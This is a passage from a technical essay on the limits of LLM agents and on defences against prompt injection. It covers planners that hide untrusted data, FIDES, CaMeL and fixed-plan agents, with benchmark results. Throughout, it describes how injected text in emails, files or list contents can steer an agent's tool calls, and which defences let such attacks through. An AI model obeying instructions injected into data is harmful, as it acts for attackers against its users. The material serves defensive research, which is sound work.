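To see why, list all the programs in the language that take a whole number and return a whole number, as *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on. Now define

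*D*(*n*) = *Pₙ*(*n*) + 1.

To compute *D*(*n*), a computer finds the *n*th program on the list, runs it on *n*, and adds 1 to the result. This always finishes, because every program on the list does. But *D* gives a different answer from *P*₁ on input 1, from *P*₂ on input 2, and so on for every program on the list, so no program in the language computes *D*. If we add *D* to the language as a new instruction, the same construction produces another function that the extended language cannot compute.

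This loss hardly matters for an office assistant, because a language with fixed loops can still sort a list, search a mailbox and add up invoices, and *D* was constructed only for the argument. A fixed limit on the total number of steps is far more restrictive. An agent limited to 100 tool calls cannot open 101 emails one at a time, whereas a loop that runs once per email finishes for every mailbox.

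### Agents that can only delegate

Memory also limits what an agent can compute. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) studies what an agent can do when this limit is fixed but its task may be arbitrarily long. The number of possible contexts is then finite, so a model that always responds to the same context in the same way is equivalent to a finite-state machine, whose next step depends only on its current state and input.

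Many agents get around a short context by delegating. The agent pauses its task, hands a subtask to a fresh context, and continues when it receives a short answer. The subtask can delegate in turn. Viriyasuthee proves that such an agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton if there are finitely many possible goals and answers and each task can have only a limited number of subtasks. A pushdown automaton is a finite-state machine with a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. The agent's stack holds its paused tasks and can grow without limit, but the agent cannot return to a paused task until it has finished everything above it.

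Suppose the office assistant receives a list of invoices, then a list of deliveries, then a list of payments, one item at a time, and must determine whether the three lists are equally long, whatever their length. A finite-state machine cannot compare even the first two. There are more possible list lengths than states, so invoice lists of two different lengths must leave the machine in the same state, and from then on it treats them alike.

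A stack is enough to compare two lists. The assistant adds an item to the stack for each invoice and removes one for each delivery, and the lists match if the stack is empty at the end. But removing the items erases the count, which the assistant still needs to check the payments.

No cleverer use of the stack solves this. By a standard result called the pumping lemma, every pushdown automaton has a number *p* such that any accepted sequence of at least *p* items can be split into five parts, *uvwxy*, with these properties:

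- The middle stretch *vwx* contains at most *p* items.
- At least one of *v* and *x* is not empty.
- The automaton also accepts *uvvwxxy*, in which *v* and *x* each appear twice.

In a list of *p* invoices, then *p* deliveries, then *p* payments, the middle stretch is too short to include both an invoice and a payment, since all *p* deliveries lie between them. Repeating *v* and *x* therefore adds items of at most two kinds. An automaton that accepts every list with equal numbers of the three kinds must also accept a list where the numbers are not all equal, so it fails at the task.

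The proof assumes that the assistant sees each item only once. If it can reread the list, it can compare invoices with deliveries on the first pass and deliveries with payments on the second. Real agents can often reread a list by repeating a search. Short lists are also manageable because they fit in the context.

### What a writable file adds

With a writable file, the assistant needs only one pass. It uses the file to keep a running count for each list and updates the counts one digit at a time, so even a long count never has to fit in its context. At the end, it compares the three counts digit by digit. More generally, a finite-state machine that can read and rewrite an unlimited file can compute anything a Turing machine can.

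Viriyasuthee shows that the agent regains full computational power, even if it can't overwrite past records, when it can add records under an unlimited supply of labels and retrieve the latest record with a given label. The system has to keep track of the labels because they may become too long for the context. Ordinary document search is not enough if each query depends only on the current context, since a finite number of contexts can produce only a finite number of queries.

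Stored results can also save a great deal of work. Suppose each step of a calculation depends on the results of all the earlier steps. An agent that can delegate but cannot look up old results has to compute them again every time. If *S*(*N*) is the minimum number of operations for step *N*, then *S*(1) = 1 and

*S*(*N*) = 1 + *S*(1) + *S*(2) + … + *S*(*N* − 1) = 2^(*N*−1).

Step 30 alone takes more than 500 million operations. With stored results, the work grows only in proportion to *N*² log *N*. The comparison assumes that each answer has a fixed maximum size, so the agent cannot pass along all the earlier results in one answer.

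In *Are Agents Just Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) sort agents by memory in much the same way and connect each class to what a checker can determine about it.

| Memory kept between steps | Equivalent machine | Can an algorithm determine whether the agent can reach a forbidden state? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Finite-state machine | Yes |
| A stack | Pushdown automaton | Yes |
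| An unlimited file | Turing machine | Not in general |

One example is an agent that books flights. If the agent stores only a destination, a date, a budget and whether the user has confirmed, a checker can calculate a limit on the probability that it books without confirmation. No general method exists for calculating this limit when the agent can keep unlimited notes and reread them, but the operator can make one possible again by capping the agent's steps or storage.

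"Yes" in the table means that an algorithm exists, though it may not be practical. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens has about 10^500,000 possible contexts, far too many to check individually. The checker therefore needs a simplified model of the agent that groups many contexts, and its result holds only if the simplified model includes everything the real agent might do.

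The two papers classify ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, differently. Viriyasuthee classifies it as a pushdown automaton. Koohestani and colleagues first classified it as a Turing machine, but a revised version of their paper makes the answer depend on whether the agent can build up an unlimited history and reread it. The revised view is more useful to an operator, because the same framework can be set up with or without such a history. The agent's tools also affect the classification, since an assistant that can save and reopen draft emails has a writable file, even if nobody intended the drafts folder as memory.

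## Agents whose planner never reads untrusted data

A writable file gives an agent full computing power, but memory does not help a planner that is not allowed to read the data its next step depends on. The dual-model pattern imposes this restriction to keep prompt injections away from the planner. In May 2025, Costa and colleagues defined tasks and planners precisely enough to work out which tasks such a planner cannot do. They also built FIDES, an agent that hides untrusted data from its planner but lets the planner read some of it when a task requires it.

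### Tasks and their solutions

The definitions start with a datastore *d*, which holds everything the tools can read or change, such as the mailbox, the calendar and the bank account. A tool call returns a result and may change the datastore. A task is a triple

*t* = (*q*, *T*, *D*),

where *q* is the user's request, *T* is the list of available tools and *D* is the set of datastores in which the agent might start. For each *d* in *D*, the task also has a set of solutions, ⟦*t*⟧(*d*). A solution is a sequence of tool calls followed by a final response to the user. If the request is to pay the printing company's invoice, *D* contains a datastore for every invoice the company might have sent, and every solution for a 400-euro invoice includes a payment of 400 euros. The agent may query its model as often as it likes along the way, so the definitions ignore those queries.

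Let Loop(*P*, *M*, *d*, *q*) be the calls and final response that an agent with planner *P* and model *M* produces when it starts from *d* with request *q*. The planner realizes the task under that model if

Loop(*P*, *M*, *d*, *q*) ∈ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) for every *d* in *D*.

Success on one mailbox is therefore not enough. A task is data-independent if

⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over every *d* in *D*.

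A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the datastore contains, and data-dependent otherwise. This condition has the same form as the one for noninterference, with sequences of calls in place of public outputs.

### A planner that sees only names

Costa and colleagues describe a variable-passing planner, which stores each tool result under a new name and shows the model only the name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the planner replaces it with the stored content just before the call runs. To forward the latest three emails to the user in a Slack message, the model requests two calls:

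```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)
```

Read literally, the definition of data independence makes this task data-dependent, although Costa and colleagues use it as their first example of a data-independent task. The planner fills in the variable before it issues the second call, so the recorded call contains the text of the emails. Two mailboxes with different emails therefore need different recorded calls, and the intersection is empty.

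The definition gives the intended answer only if it compares calls before the planner fills in the variables. Let a plan *p* be a sequence of calls and a final response that contain only fixed text and names of earlier results. Let *p*(*d*) be the sequence that results from running *p* on *d* and filling in the names. A task is data-independent if there is a plan *p* such that

*p*(*d*) ∈ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) for every *d* in *D*.

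*Trident* (2026), which presents a later agent with a similar barrier, includes this correction in its definitions. It compares runs by tool names, literal arguments and the names of hidden results, but not the hidden contents.

### Why it can solve only data-independent tasks

Costa and colleagues state without proof that a variable-passing planner that cannot look inside its variables can solve only data-independent tasks. The claim follows from applying the indistinguishability argument one step at a time to any two datastores in *D*, with the model's random choices fixed.

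- **At the start,** the history contains only the user's request, so it is the same in both runs.
- **When the model replies,** it has the same history in both runs and gives the same reply. This is either the same final response or a call to the same tool with the same arguments, before the planner fills them in.
- **When the tool returns,** the two results may differ, but the planner stores them under the same new name and adds only that name to the history. The histories therefore still match.

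Both runs follow the same plan. This holds for any two datastores, so the planner follows a single plan *p* from all of them. If the planner realizes the task, then *p* solves it from every datastore, so the task is data-independent. Conversely, a model could carry out any data-independent task if it happened to request the right plan's calls in order.

The result holds for every model. It also holds when a quarantined model is added, provided that its answers go into variables too, because the quarantined model is then just another tool. But a new tool can make a task data-independent, and untrusted data can then affect the outcome without changing the plan. For example, a designer could supply a tool that reads the mail and creates a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting. The planner would make the same call for every mailbox, but an outsider could still cause an event by sending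 an email.

The proof also assumes that the variable names reveal nothing about the data. The version that Costa and colleagues tested gives each item in a list its own variable, so the planner can see how many items there are. In one recorded run, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner cannot read the channel names or the messages, but one channel returns an empty list, so it adds Alice to that channel. The planner could not have known which channel to choose without seeing the list lengths, but showing them also lets anyone who can post messages influence which channel Alice is added to.

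### Three requests about email

Costa and colleagues compare planners on three requests. Under their policy, a tool call is safe if the model chose it using only trusted inputs, and all emails count as untrusted. Their basic planner puts every tool result straight into the history, as most agents do.

The first request is the one above to forward three emails. The basic planner can do this, but it breaks the policy because the emails are already in the history when the model chooses the call that sends the message. The variable-passing planner follows the policy because the model has seen only a variable name.

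In the second request, the user wants a summary of the three emails instead. The basic planner breaks the policy at the same step. The variable-passing planner has to open the variable to write the summary, so it also breaks the policy when it sends the message. If a quarantined model writes the summary, as in the dual-model pattern, the planner can send it without reading it and so comply with the policy. A stricter policy could also require the message to be trusted, which would block corrupted summaries but also uncorrupted ones.

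The third request is to check the three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event. This task is data-dependent, because a mailbox with a meeting request needs an event and a mailbox without one must not get one. The basic planner can do the task, but creating the event breaks the policy. The variable-passing planner cannot do it even with a quarantined model, unless it opens a variable. If it opens the emails themselves, it is exposed to any instructions in them. FIDES offers a narrower option:

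1. The planner requests the emails and receives a name for them.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and requires the answer to be true or false.
3. It opens the answer.
4. If the answer is true, it asks the quarantined model for the details of the event and receives a name for them.
5. It creates the event with the stored details.

Step 5 still breaks the original policy, because whether the agent creates an event depends on an answer derived from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues therefore propose a weaker policy that accepts a Boolean, since a true-or-false value is unlikely to deliver an injected instruction. FIDES can express this policy because its labels can include a data type, and it orders types by how much information they can carry. An attacker can still make the agent create a false meeting or leave out a real one.

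### Labels on calls, arguments and results

FIDES puts one label on the decision to make a call and a separate label on each argument. When the assistant forwards the emails, the decision and the recipient are trusted and the message is untrusted. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. Such a policy cannot help the basic planner, because after it reads the emails, everything the model writes is labeled untrusted.

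A tool call's result gets the join of the labels on the decision to make the call, the arguments, and everything the tool may have read. Any data the tool may have changed gets the same label. An attacker's text therefore does not become trusted when the agent saves it to a file and reads it back.

FIDES hides a result only if showing it would make the history's label more restrictive. For example, the planner can see the amount and date of a bank transaction, which count as trusted, while the subject line stays in a variable. The plan may therefore depend on trusted data, and the theorem applies with that data held fixed. If, for some trusted data, no single plan works for every possible value of the untrusted data, the planner cannot complete the task without opening a variable. Once it opens an untrusted variable, the gate blocks payments and other consequential calls.

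Microsoft has since released two experimental versions with different designs. According to Microsoft's developer post *Information-flow control*, the version in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent keeps a single label for the whole context, much like the basic planner with checks. The version in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, hides untrusted results in variables by default. If a developer turns this off, a single untrusted document makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation.

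### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues show that these labels can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, introduced in 2016 to describe what such tracking achieves. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two datastores contain the same public data. Suppose the agent starts from *d*₁ and makes some calls, and let *g* be the combined effect of those calls on a datastore. Explicit secrecy requires that

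*g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂) whenever *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂.

Explicit secrecy applies the same calls to both datastores, even if the agent would have chosen different calls from *d*₂, whereas noninterference would run the agent again from *d*₂. Explicit secrecy therefore detects a call that copies a secret into public data, but not what the choice of calls reveals. Here too, *g* has to treat variables as names. If *g* contained the text that the planner filled in, a copied secret would look like fixed text and the definition would not detect the leak.

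Suppose the office assistant reads a confidential audit and forwards a public notice only if the audit found no problems. Explicit secrecy allows the call because the notice contains no secrets, but noninterference forbids it because anyone who receives the notice learns the result of the audit. Schoepe and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other. The program from Hunt and Sands sets *l* to *h* if *h* is 0, and to 0 otherwise. It satisfies noninterference but fails explicit secrecy, because one of its runs copies the secret.

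Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference is too restrictive for agents, because enforcing it would essentially mean banning every call that may change public data after any call that may read secrets. The ban on sending mail after opening a confidential file is a narrower form of this rule. Their objection is reasonable for a planner that reads what its tools return, because labels cannot show which later decisions depended on the secret.

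The objection is weaker for a planner that sees only names. By the proof above, such a planner follows the same plan whatever the hidden data are, so its choice of calls reveals nothing about them. *Trident* includes a Lean-checked proof of the corresponding result for integrity. If the planner receives no answers or status messages that depend on untrusted data, every attacker input leads to the same observable sequence of calls, for fixed random choices and user decisions. So an agent can have the stronger guarantee for its plan, but must give up data-dependent tasks.

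### Attacks on FIDES in AgentDojo

To see how much this matters in practice, Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand. The benchmark doesn't label which data is untrusted, so they treated a field as untrusted if at least one of its attacks targets that field.

| Kind of task | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
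| Data-independent with a quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Twenty of the 97 tasks are data-dependent. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

The researchers then attacked agents based on GPT-4o with injected text that named the available tools and told the model to call them. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner, 21 against FIDES, which can then open any variable, and none against the variable-passing planner. With policy checks, no injections succeeded against any of the three.

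Costa and colleagues arrived at these totals after a manual review. AgentDojo's scoring counted 3 successes against FIDES with checks and 20 against the basic planner with checks. Costa and colleagues excluded attacks that the benchmark counted as successes even though the gate had blocked the call. They also excluded actions that their policy allows, such as adding a calendar event with no participants, and attacks that only change the agent's reply, such as making it recommend a particular hotel. The first exclusion is clearly right, but whether the other two are right depends on what an operator considers harmful.

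The zero also depends on how the test policies treat arguments. For payments, they check only whether the decision to pay is trusted, and ignore the labels of the amount and the account number. If an attacker has changed the account number on an invoice and the user asks the assistant to pay it, the assistant could pass the attacker's number to the payment tool in a variable. The attack in the test mainly tries to trigger extra tool calls, so it provides little evidence about this simpler fraud. A policy that required a trusted account number would prevent it, but the assistant could then pay only accounts it knew from a trusted source.

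### Which failures a better model removes

Costa and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, completed tasks when there were no attacks. Each pair of figures gives the completion rate without policy checks, then with them, averaged over five runs.

| Planner and model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, GPT-4o | 75.0% → 37.0% | 70.0% → 73.0% | 98.8% → 37.5% | 93.3% → 20.0% |
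| Variable-passing, GPT-4o | 47.5% → 48.0% | 43.0% → 44.0% | 57.4% → 56.3% | 38.1% → 35.2% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 63.5% → 59.0% | 50.0% → 41.0% | 65.0% → 52.5% | 63.8% → 47.6% |
| Basic, o1 | 70.0% → 48.0% | 82.0% → 75.0% | 96.2% → 37.5% | 87.6% → 17.1% |
| Variable-passing, o1 | 24.5% → 26.0% | 2.0% → 4.0% | 28.8% → 33.8% | 17.2% → 17.1% |
| FIDES, o1 | 77.5% → 64.5% | 75.0% → 68.0% | 78.8% → 56.2% | 79.0% → 54.3% |

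With checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. The exception was travel, where GPT-4o had trouble handling variables. The checks also didn't lower the basic planner's completion rate there, because many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the planner has read untrusted data.

Many of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o were ordinary planning mistakes. GPT-4o mixed up variable names and did not use the quarantined model consistently. In one Slack task, it made the context untrusted by listing all the channels, although the user had already named the right one. With o1, FIDES's completion rate without checks rose by 17 points on average, to about 6 points below the basic planner's. On travel tasks with checks, it rose from 41% to 68%.

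Other failures would happen with any model. In two of the banking tasks, the agent has to follow instructions in a file to schedule a payment or change the user's details. As with Randori, no model can do this under the policy unless someone endorses the file.

The classification roughly shows how much a better model could still gain. In banking, 56.2% of the tasks are data-independent, including those that need a quarantined model, and in Slack 57.1% are. FIDES with o1 and checks completed 56.2% and 54.3%, which leaves little room for improvement. The close match is partly coincidence, because FIDES can also complete a data-dependent task if it needs no consequential call after opening a variable. In the workspace environment, 95% of the tasks are data-independent, but FIDES completed only 64.5%. Most of that gap is not due to the restriction, since the basic planner completed only 70% even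 without checks.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without one of its main features, which forces the quarantined model's answers into fixed types, because most AgentDojo tasks do not need it. The results therefore do not show how many more data-dependent tasks the agent could complete if a single Boolean were revealed.

### Tasks that succeeded by guessing

With GPT-4o, the variable-passing planner completed 43% of the travel tasks, although none of them is data-independent without a quarantined model. This does not contradict the theorem, which rules out only a single plan that works for every datastore, because AgentDojo tests each task on only one. In some travel tasks, the planner recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings. In a banking task, the user asked what a New Year's gift had cost. The planner could not read the transaction descriptions, but only one transaction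 had taken place on 1 January, so it reported that amount. Other successes came from incomplete scoring, or from tasks where the correct response is to do nothing.

In one banking task, FIDES itself succeeded this way with its checks on. The user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the untrusted subject lines. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening any of the subject lines. The gate allowed this because the planner had read only trusted data, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. If the suspicious payment had been small and only its subject line had been unusual, the planner would have missed it by reasoning the same way.

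Variable passing did much worse with o1, scoring 2% to 29% without checks, although Costa and colleagues write that it "performs well" with this model. The planner is instructed to stop if it needs to see hidden data, and o1 may have followed that instruction more often. If so, the lower scores more accurately measure what this planner can do.

### Later tests of FIDES

GPT-4o and o1 are old models, and later tests help separate the effect of the model from that of the restriction. Kolluri and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo without human approvals, where it completed 50.3% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 57.1% with GPT-5. Under the same enforcement, PRUDENTIA, a label-aware planner they built on FIDES, completed 72.7% with GPT-5. About 79% of the tasks are data-independent, so planning accounts for much of FIDES's remaining shortfall with GPT-5.

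AgentDojo understates the effect of the restriction on agents that mostly do data-dependent work. *Trident* introduced ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which have plans that depend partly on untrusted content. Without human approvals or attacks, FIDES completed 4.4% of these tasks with GPT-4.1 and 3.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same conditions, it completed 25.8% and 38.1% of AgentDojo tasks. Kolluri and colleagues reported much higher AgentDojo figures, perhaps partly because *Trident* used different models and the version of FIDES in Agent Framework.

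When the test automatically approved every call that FIDES would otherwise have blocked, completion on ReplanInject in runs with attacks rose from 5.1% to 36.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 3.3% to 75.2% with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet could therefore plan most of these tasks, and the policy had been the main obstacle. But automatic approval also let 6.5% of the attacks succeed with GPT-4.1 and 6.0% with Sonnet 4.5. A user who rejected every request that showed the attacker's call would have stopped all of these attacks.

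## Agents that must fix their plan before they look

FIDES chooses its tool calls one at a time and can open a variable when it needs to see the contents. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), can't do this because its planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs. But the program can test data that the planner never sees, so CaMeL can do some tasks that a planner limited to passing variables cannot. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after more than two years of "alarmingly little progress".

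### From request to program

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a later agent of the same kind as CaMeL and describes how CaMeL divides the work. A privileged model translates the user's request into code. An interpreter runs the code and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy written for that tool. When the program needs a fact from an email or a web page, it passes the text to a quarantined model and gets back a value.

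Suppose the user of the office assistant wants the printing company's invoice paid if it is below 500 euros. The planner could write:

```
mail := read_latest_email(from=printer)
bill := ask_quarantined("What is the amount?", mail)
if bill < 500 then pay(printer, bill)
              else notify_user(mail)
```

The planner writes the program before seeing the invoice, so the program is the same for 400 euros as for 600, though it handles the two amounts differently. An email cannot add a line to the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives machine-checked definitions of several agent designs, states the guarantee that, with a fixed plan, untrusted content can affect a run only through the values that the plan computes with. It can therefore still influence which of the branches already in the plan the agent takes.

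In the comparison with TACIT, CaMeL completed between 63% and 81% of the tasks in three AgentDojo environments. Its policies can cause more failures than its fixed plans do. In Garby and colleagues' banking test with GPT-5.2, turning on the policy checks cut CaMeL's successes by almost half.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) say in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that CaMeL and FIDES both face a fundamental limit when untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. Two of them, Shumailov and Tramèr, also worked on CaMeL. In one AgentDojo task of this kind, the agent must make a payment by following the instructions in a document. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's developers do not aim to stop attacks made through such a document.

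### Lists, branches and loops

What a fixed plan can do depends on the language the planner writes it in. The simplest language allows only a list of calls without branches, in which later calls can use the results of earlier ones by name. Such a plan can forward the latest three emails, but it cannot pay one invoice and query another depending on their contents.

Branches add a choice between calls. Suppose the assistant has to handle an invoice with two tests:

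```
if bill < 500     then pay          else notify_user
if has_due_date   then add_to_calendar
```

This plan has four possible outcomes: pay, pay and add a calendar entry, notify the user, or notify the user and add a calendar entry. In general, a plan with *k* yes-or-no tests and no loops has

at least *k* + 1 and at most 2^*k* possible routes.

A test that the program reaches on every route doubles the number of routes, while a test that it reaches on only one route adds one. Three tests therefore give between four and eight routes. A task that requires *N* different sequences of calls needs at least log₂ *N* tests, however good the model that writes the plan.

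A plan without loops also has a maximum number of steps. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week." The planner doesn't know how many collaborators there are. If the plan can send at most ten emails, it fails for a user with eleven collaborators. A loop that emails each person on the list would work for any number of collaborators, and so would a mail tool that accepts any number of addresses in one call.

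Loops do not help in the same way with "do what the to-do list says". If the list may call for any sequence of actions that the tools allow, a plan that succeeds on every list must be able to produce every such sequence, so whoever writes the list can make the agent do anything it is able to do. The planner could write such a plan, with a loop that gets the next action from the quarantined model and a branch for every tool, but fixing that plan in advance would not restrict what the agent can do. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL, running without policy checks, wrote such a loop for a task that required following a file's instructions, and lost its protection as a result.

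So an assistant cannot complete every such task and also prevent the list's author from choosing its actions. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that a plan language recreates the ordinary agent loop if it lets a program call other agents and run whatever they return. A user can avoid the problem by narrowing the request. If the assistant should do only the chores that involve booking a room or ordering paper, the plan needs only a loop with two branches, and an outsider who edits the list can cause only room bookings and paper orders.

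### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for agents that resist prompt injection and apply them in ten case studies of imagined products. Most of the patterns fit on the scale from a single choice to a full program. The examples in the last column come from these case studies.

| Pattern | What the agent can plan | A task it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A choice from a fixed menu, with no results returned to the model | Finding files from a loose description of their contents |
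| Plan, then execute | A straight list of calls | Choosing a command according to the result of the last one |
| Map-reduce | The same question about each document, then a combined result | Reporting what reviewers say about a product outside the preset categories |
| Dual model | Calls on hidden data, with strictly limited answers visible | Learning to use outside code from its explanations and examples |
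| Code, then execute | A program with branches and loops | Reading query results to judge whether they answer the question |
| Context minimisation | Any of these, but the model forgets the user's wording before it replies | Adapting a diagnosis to remarks that the symptom summary left out |

Context minimisation protects against malicious text in the user's own request, so it does not belong on the scale. CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute".

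A fixed list of commands protects less than it seems to if the model can choose their arguments later. In one of the case studies, the plan for an assistant that tidies a user's files allows only a search command and a move command. Text in a file could still cause the model to use them to find sensitive documents and move them to a public drive.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the actions an email and calendar assistant takes, or their order, should depend on untrusted data. They expect a sufficiently flexible plan to preserve most uses. That seems right for requests such as the holiday notice. It is less convincing for people who use their inbox as a to-do list, since the work that needs doing then depends on what colleagues' emails say.

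### Fixed programs on real websites

Piet and colleagues tried to measure how often a task needs a plan that changes during the run. Six annotators examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum, a code repository and other sites. The annotators judged that a program written in advance could complete each one. For 699 tasks (81%), the program would need no language model while running, and for the other 161 it would need a quarantined one to interpret text.

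This is an upper bound, because the annotators did not run an agent and assumed that every site offers a complete set of documented functions. The forum's programming interface covers only a third of its tasks. A planner cannot rely in advance on what a click will do, since the same position on the screen might open a product page or place an order.

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then wrote the missing functions by hand for four of the sites and built such an agent, called Baya. It completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, averaged over three models. An ordinary agent, which chose each step after seeing the last result and could use both these functions and a browser, completed 66.7%. In a separate test, no injection attack succeeded against Baya. A fixed plan can therefore do better than step-by-step choice when the task allows it, although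 the ordinary agent beat Baya on the shop's administration site with two of the three models.

Baya also allows a direct comparison of plan languages, because an earlier version wrote its plans as structured lists in JSON, a standard data format, and the current version writes Python programs. Completion rose on every site with all three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average across the four sites rose from 66.9% to 82.4%. The JSON plans already allowed conditions and repetition, so the gain did not come from adding branches or loops. Chow and colleagues attribute it to the data processing between calls, such as ranking records or working through many pages of results. The Python version also used almost seven times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra work put into each plan.

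Baya makes one exception to the rule against looking. If a program fails, the planner may revise it up to three times, using error messages that contain no website content. A message might indicate that a request lacks a quantity, but it may not repeat a product description. Chow and colleagues still exclude requests such as finding an email from the boss and following whatever instructions it contains. If a need arises during a run that the program did not provide for, they suggest returning control to the user, who can type a new request. This keeps the instructions trusted but requires the user to be present.

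### Steps that nobody foresaw

A planner may fail to write a branch that its plan language allows. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to adapt to what it finds, such as a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, three of those models completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks, and the fourth completed 10%.

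The language limit alone probably does not explain a score of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies the same 60 tasks by what the user's request leaves open: the action in 12, only a parameter in 30, and nothing in the other 18. A program could include a branch for a login page, but only if its planner expected that page. *AutoDojo* also notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools, so unsuitable policies may have contributed to the failures.

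AgentDojo hardly tests this ability. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks need planning during the run, whereas Costa and colleagues classed 20 as data-dependent. Branches could account for much of the difference, since a program written in advance can use them to make different calls for different data. But the two groups sorted the tasks by hand and asked different questions, so the difference of 14 is only a rough estimate of how many tasks need branches but no planning during the run.

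### Planning a whole computer session

Foreseeing every step is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at a screenshot before each click. Foerster and colleagues instead had the planner write a program for the entire session in advance, and a quarantined vision model examined the screen as the program ran.

At first this worked badly, so they instructed the planner to build each step in three parts, which they call observe, verify and act:

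1. The program asks the vision model to describe the screen.
2. A second quarantined query compares the description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false.
3. The interpreter takes the corresponding branch, which might click a button at coordinates that the vision model has supplied.

The instructions also include standard routines for common situations, such as cookie banners and failed clicks. The plans became much longer, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

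| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, basic instructions | Screen tasks, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in browsers, office software and other desktop programs. On 60 tasks that a small model called UI-TARS could do without isolation, the basic version succeeded on 11 within three attempts, and the new version, which has fallbacks, succeeded on 35.

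Their main result is that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. The isolated version solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first. Counting the best of five assumes that someone can tell which attempt will succeed, and a failed attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

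The reported 19% improvement for small models needs a similar correction. UI-TARS's score rose from 24.4% to 29.0% with isolation and three attempts per task, but both figures count as successes 30 tasks that the benchmark cannot grade. On the other 339 tasks, the isolated agent solved 51 on its first attempt, slightly fewer than the 60 that the undefended agent solved, apparently also with one attempt per task.

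### Can planning remove data dependence?

From these results, Foerster and colleagues conclude that tasks that seem data-dependent can often be reduced to data-independent ones. They suggest training the planner on the kinds of tasks it will face, adding more screen checks, and explaining to the planner how to plan.

Under Costa and colleagues' definition, however, a branch does not make a task data-independent. If the agent must close a cookie banner when one appears and must not click there otherwise, the two cases still require different calls, even though the planner has written one program that handles both. A more accurate claim would be that many data-dependent tasks need only a limited set of responses, which a good planner can list in advance.

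The evidence for even this narrower claim comes from tasks that make it easy to satisfy. Foerster and colleagues remark that current benchmarks rely less on reacting in real time than people had thought, and that many OSWorld tasks are data-independent. In one, the agent has to reach a particular page of a medical website. It doesn't know where the buttons are, but the user's request already determines what it should do. Success on such tasks is weak evidence of how an agent would perform if its work arrived by email. The WebArena count has the same weakness, because none of the benchmark's tasks needs a new plan, so it cannot show how often tasks elsewhere do.

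*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that an agent with a full advance plan stopped early more often than the standard WebArena agent and got as far as giving an answer less often. The paper recommends full advance plans for highly structured sites with rigid rules. An operator can judge whether a proposed use suits such a plan by listing the responses the work might require. If the list is short and stable, a fixed program may be enough.

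Better models should make longer lists practical. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planning models on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved the most, 12, and weaker planners tended to leave out fallback branches. But however well a model plans, it cannot know what request an unread email contains.

### Plans that persist across requests

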